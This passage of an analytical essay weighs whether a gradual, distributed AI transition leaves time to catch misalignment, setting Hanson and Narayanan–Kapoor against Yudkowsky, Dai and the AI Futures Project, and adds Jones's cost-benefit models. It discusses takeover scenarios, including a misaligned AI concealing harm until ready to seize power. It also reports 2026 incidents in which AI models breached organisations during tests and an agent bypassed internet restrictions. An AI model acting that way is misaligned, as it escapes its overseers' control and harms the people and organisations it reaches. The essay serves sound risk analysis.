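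The dissolution of the English monasteries is an even closer match for what Mowshowitz describes. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed hundreds of religious houses and took their land, much of which he sold to nobles and gentry. His daughter Mary restored Catholicism in the 1550s, but Parliament would not accept the Pope's authority again until the new owners were sure of keeping their estates. The class that had profited from overriding the monks' property rights took great care to protect its own. Many of the monks received pensions, so losing the land did not always leave them without an income.

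These cases suggest that the law protects weak owners when stronger people can imagine themselves, or someone they love, in the same position. Workers expect to grow old, parents want their children to inherit safely, and countries that seize foreigners' assets risk having their own citizens' assets seized in return. An AI will never become an elderly human, and unless its developers have made it care about people, it may not want to protect any human, so the pensioners are weaker evidence than they first appear. The comparison would be much more reassuring if AIs served their owners faithfully, because each owner would then have a strong defender.

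Economic harm doesn't always deter governments from seizing property either. In 1972, President Idi Amin gave tens of thousands of Uganda's Asian residents ninety days to leave and handed many of their businesses to his supporters. They had run a large part of Uganda's trade, and the economy suffered badly. A later government returned many of the properties in the 1990s, partly because it wanted the owners' money and skills back. People who no longer worked would have no skills to offer in return, and an economy run by AIs would probably not need their money.

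## Whether gradual change leaves time to notice and correct mistakes

Besides ownership, economists point to the time that gradual change allows. If AI takes over the economy in many small steps, most mistakes should be small too, and people can learn from each one before it does much harm. Hanson therefore expects people to cope with most problems as they appear, and sees little point in working on AI risk long beforehand. But even if people can solve these problems, they may need to start early.

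### Hanson's case for waiting

In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson agreed that AI would eventually deserve a lot of attention, but said it was probably too soon. He argued that people who wait will know much more about how AI systems work, who sells them and on what terms, and that any money they save in the meantime will grow. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He also feared that after decades of premature warnings, the public would ignore the problem when it became urgent.

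Hanson expects owners to find problems early enough to fix them, and liability and insurance to cover harm to outsiders. In 2023 he wrote that a decade-long transition would leave "plenty of time" for ordinary software testing to reveal misalignment. Until problems appear, he would either save resources or look for better ways to control existing organisations, which he expects AI ventures to resemble.

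In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to that 2023 post, Hanson argued with a software developer about whether firms would notice mistakes. Hanson said that almost every business tracks its revenue closely, so it would soon find out if unhappy customers were leaving. The developer answered that software is full of bugs anyway, because it's hard to connect a fall in revenue with a particular bug, changing suppliers is expensive, and customers often have only a few to choose from. The developer added that firms watch their payment and sign-up pages carefully, since faults there cost them sales at once, but can be careless elsewhere. The developer also doubted that a misaligned AI would hurt its owner's revenue before it was ready to take over.

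Owners' self-interest protects well against faults that annoy customers, but poorly against the influence-seeking systems in Part II of Christiano's story.

Hanson's advice to wait also depended on his belief that advanced AI was at least a century away. Christiano gave a 15 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35 per cent chance within twenty. In 2019 Hanson called these estimates "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them. He still wanted a few people to keep watch and tell everyone else when trouble was near. He thought useful safety work usually starts from a concrete design, and by 2026 there were many concrete systems, with paying customers and well-documented failures. Hanson could answer that these may not much resemble the systems that eventually run the economy. But the comparison with the year 1000 no longer fits, because nobody then had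 an early version of a nuclear weapon to study.

### Whether there is only one chance

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will get only one chance to align an AI capable of taking over the world, because failure would leave nobody to try again. Without a local takeoff, however, no single release has to be perfect. Developers can release a flawed system, watch how it fails and fix the next version. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became hostile in long conversations in early 2023, but its successors mostly haven't. Similarly, if each generation of genetically engineered people were slightly more capable than the last, there would be no particular birth at which "the superhuman" arrived and everything had to go right.

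The reply is that people would still have only one chance to avoid the first failure they couldn't recover from, however many systems it involved. Developers may learn a lot from an AI that tries to seize power and fails, but they can't learn from it how a stronger one would behave when it expected to succeed. In a distributed transition, the decisive moment might be the year in which cities came to depend so heavily on automated suppliers that shutting them down would cause a famine, rather than any release. There would be no warning at the time, and people might realise only afterwards that the year had been decisive.

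Gradual change gives people many chances to correct individual AI systems, but perhaps only one chance to avoid handing over too much to them in total. Similarly, a bank can learn from each bad loan and still be bankrupted by the combined losses.

Early chances to correct mistakes help more if people learn faster than the danger grows. Suppose there are ten generations of AI, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing in a way that people can't undo. The total risk is then about 40 per cent. If lessons from each generation halve the risk of the next, the total falls to just under 10 per cent. But if the risk starts at only 0.1 per cent and doubles each time, because capabilities grow faster than safety improves, the total is 72 per cent. Even then, there is a 97 per cent chance that the first five generations pass without such a failure, so their good record is weak evidence that later ones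 will be safe unless the remaining risk is falling.

### How quickly AI spreads

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a conclusion close to Hanson's without relying on his account of innovation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but left people in control. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because new methods must become products, and organisations must then change how they work to use them. Electricity brought factories large gains only after nearly forty years, when owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised their staff. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

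Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI most slowly where mistakes would do the most harm. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. More generally, an AI would have to perform well in minor roles before anyone gave it a major one. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would switch it off long before it could run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that AI will also help people solve. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

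The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most aggressive adopters, not the most careful, determine how fast AI spreads. The paper cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, largely without going through their hospitals, and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. In July 2025, the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" as a result. X briefly withdrew Grok and then brought it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The group is most concerned about adoption by governments, armed forces and AI companies, which can use each new model to build the next without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise.

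Both sides' figures can be right because they measure different things. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still signs the prescription, so widespread use doesn't mean that people have handed over decisions. But Narayanan and Kapoor count on organisations testing a system before they trust it, and staff who use AI without permission skip that testing. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that slow early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

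Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the risk to be zero. The AI Futures Project compares this view to one some people held in early March 2020, that a global pandemic required too many unproven assumptions to worry about. The group acknowledges that it chose a case where the worriers were right, and that other scares, such as the one about Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded. It argues that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if there were none. How much protection is justified depends on how likely the danger is and what preparing for it would require.

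### Who could act on a warning

People often see a problem coming and fail to stop it. The AI Futures Project's examples include government debt, unaffordable housing and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture, but doctors kept overprescribing antibiotics for decades. Governments did act to protect the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy it, scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out. This was easier partly because a few companies made most of the gases and could sell substitutes.

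Warnings are easier to ignore when the harm falls on someone else. Narayanan and Kapoor describe safety races in American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines, where companies saved money by endangering workers or customers. These races ended when regulators made the companies bear the cost. The race to build self-driving cars has gone better so far. Waymo, the most cautious of four leading developers, is also the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But a crash is easy to blame on a car, while it's much harder to prove that a social media company's recommendations have harmed a society, and neither customers nor regulators have done much to restrain social media companies. The harms in Part I of Christiano's story are more like those of social media than those of a car crash.

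Hanson's remedy for harm to outsiders is liability, which works only up to the value of what the defendant owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion sells an AI with one chance in 1,000 of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. It would refuse to spend $50 million to remove the danger. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could pay a trillion dollars, and courts could charge companies heavily for near misses. Neither would work against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue, so governments would have to require precautions in advance.

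Governments are slow, and a remedy that is fast enough today could be much too slow in the economy Hanson expects. The table shows how much the economy would grow between when a problem appears and when a remedy arrives.

| Delay before the remedy | Economy doubles every 15 years | Every year | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.002 times | 1.03 times | 1.08 times |
| Six months | 1.02 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
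| Three years | 1.15 times | 8 times | 512 times |

A company that finds and fixes a fault within two weeks can keep up even at the fastest pace, but a legislature that takes three years can't. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the first of its rules for high-risk systems will now apply in December 2027, after a delay described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). AI could make lawmakers, inspectors and courts faster too, but the pace of elections and treaties depends on how quickly people can think and argue. Leaving elections and treaties to machines as well would be part of the loss of influence people were trying to avoid.

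When AI development is distributed, more parties must also agree to stop. If one project were far ahead, its own caution might be enough, but projects that are close together would all have to stop. Suppose a voluntary pause works only if every developer keeps to it, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of doing so. The pause would work about 90 per cent of the time with two developers, but only 36 per cent with twenty. Hanson expects the wide spread of AI to protect people from any single system, but it also makes it harder for people to stop all the systems.

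Some steps can't be reversed, even if everyone agrees they should be. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy. Lost skills are also hard to recover. For such dangers, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They mostly oppose restricting who may build powerful AI, because relying on a few suppliers creates single points of failure. They admit that spreading the technology widely could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one were ever possible.

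Narayanan and Kapoor defended this approach again in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). In passages quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, they argue that extraordinary measures restrict people for harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, limit the freedom of people who aren't responsible, and bypass normal government. But they also have to explain why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. If governments neglect cheap and uncontroversial preparations, it is hard to be confident that they will use the time gradual change gives them.

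### Whether a late start could catch up

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, answered Hanson in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019). He offered four reasons for working on alignment early that don't require one AI to take over the world:

- Property rights probably won't survive a large gap in capability between people and AIs.
- Aligned AIs may cost much more to design and run, so if misaligned ones reach the market first, aligned ones may never catch up.
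- AIs could come to control most of the economy over what is a long time for them but only a few years for people.
- AIs cleverer than people may learn to change what people believe and want, and someone whose property was safe might still be unable to protect their own mind without a trustworthy AI.

Dai's point about cost gives the clearest reason to start early, because it depends on which kind of AI arrives first. His point about persuasion has become less speculative since he wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This result weakens the assumption that people will always be able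 to judge a warning for themselves. It doesn't refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out about an earlier test.

Hanson replied to Dai that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources spent on it, not how long people work, so society can make a large effort once signs of trouble appear. Others in the discussion doubted this, arguing that fifty physicists of Einstein's ability wouldn't have discovered general relativity fifty times as fast, because much of the work had to happen in sequence. One participant guessed that a software project's output is proportional to the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers.

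These views imply very different prospects for a late start. Suppose a problem would take 100 researchers twenty years, but the warning comes only two years before the deadline. If only total effort matters, 1,000 researchers can finish in time, but the logarithmic rule would require 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, which is more than ten billion times the world's population. The same participant noted that a late start has better prospects if the solution is a single breakthrough that any small team could make, since ten times as many teams would find it about ten times as fast. Alignment probably includes both kinds of problem.

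The fast AI researchers that Davidson hopes for could ease the time limit. If they thought fifty times as fast as people, they could do a century of work in two years. But people would need to check the results, and learning how to do that is one of the jobs that might have to start early.

Dai also questioned whether saving money now would buy much more research later. If the shortage is of talented researchers, a rush of funding after a warning won't immediately produce more of them. Someone else argued for Hanson's side that a distributed transition would attract plenty of money once its dangers became visible, so today's money should go to preparing for a local takeoff, which might give no warning. Hanson added that every research field asks for more funding, and that outsiders shouldn't simply believe the people who would receive it. That is a fair reason to demand evidence, but it applies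 less to Dai, who said he took no salary for this work.

### A partial test in 2026

In 2026, two AI companies paused some of their training after security incidents involving AI systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

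On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then paused almost all training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

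This is close to what Hanson predicted. The systems were too weak to do lasting damage, and the companies that owned them had commercial and legal reasons to care. They accepted costly delays, and OpenAI withheld a product it could have sold.

Other details are less reassuring. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. The Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July, although they went back to April. OpenAI's September failure came after it had paused, added safeguards and resumed. Pausing is also easiest while nobody depends on a system. Shelving an unreleased model costs its developer money, but switching off systems that run hospitals or power stations could kill people.

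Warnings also have to reach people outside the company. The legal research institute LawAI argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that incidents like these could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. It cites two more incidents that came to light only later, one involving the software repository RubyGems in May and the other an Australian government health portal in June. Elsewhere LawAI argues that governments should keep their options open because advanced AI may arrive within ten years, nobody knows what form it will take, and some government oversight is inevitable.

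Meanwhile, the companies had made fewer promises about stopping. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Anthropic openly changed its policy because of the competitive pressure that Critch described. It still paused some work that summer, but delaying the riskiest training by a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than letting a rival take the lead.

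Attempts to act together began in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The companies will police themselves, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). By 7 October,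 it was too early to tell whether the accord or the new force would change what companies do.

In 2026, warnings led to action, mostly within weeks and mostly by the companies whose systems had failed. Nobody tested whether rivals would stop for one another or whether a government would make them stop.

### How much protection is worth paying for

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University who studies growth, has asked how much risk people should accept for AI's benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he imagines that using AI makes consumption grow quickly but carries a constant yearly chance of human extinction. Society can stop using it at any time, keeping what it has gained and ending the risk. In his simplest model, people should continue as long as

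growth rate / yearly risk of extinction > value of a year of life / a year's consumption

Judging by what people pay to reduce other risks, a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. People should therefore go ahead with AI only if the annual growth in consumption it brings, divided by the annual risk, is more than six. If AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and the risk is 1 per cent a year, the ratio is 10, so they should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is 5 and they shouldn't start. The threshold rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma).

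| γ | Years of using AI before stopping | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

When γ is 1, the right side rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. It therefore rises from 6 to 10 once consumption has grown about 55-fold (*e*⁴), which takes forty years at 10 per cent growth. People would then accept a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, which many economists consider at least as realistic, they would stop after less than five years. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would greatly lengthen their lives, because they would be weighing lives against lives rather than against consumption.

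*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) compares the risk from AI with the risk from Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent in the pandemic, and many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large. In the paper's model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the size of the risk, the value of life relative to consumption, and the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent.

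American agencies typically value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over ten to twenty years, that sum would justify spending roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income each year if the money removed the danger completely. It might well not, but even allowing for this, Jones concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year can be justified, even if people care nothing about future generations.

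A rough calculation shows why the threshold is so low. One per cent of American output is about $860 per person each year. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending that much is worthwhile when it lowers each person's yearly chance of death by at least one in 12,000. If AI carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone over a decade, or about 0.1 per cent a year, the spending has to remove only about a twelfth of that risk.

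Jones's equations include the probability that people die but not the cause, so the same calculation applies whether one AI takes over or a thousand firms use up the farmland. The cause does matter when deciding how to spend money on safety, because making one laboratory's system safer may do little about competition between laboratories. The calculation also leaves out relative disempowerment, since death is the only harm it counts.

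Hanson could accept the formula but dispute the numbers. His comparison with the year 1000 implies that early spending hardly reduces the risk, and if it doesn't reduce the risk at all, the right amount to spend is zero. Dai's reasons imply that early spending reduces the risk more than later spending would. Jones shows how confident someone must be to spend nothing, but he doesn't settle this disagreement.

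The Jones models also leave out the assumption Hanson relies on most, that people learn about the danger as they go. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman include learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, the best policy is to adopt a new technology slowly at first and speed up as evidence of its safety accumulates. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't bear all the damage won't choose that pace on their own.
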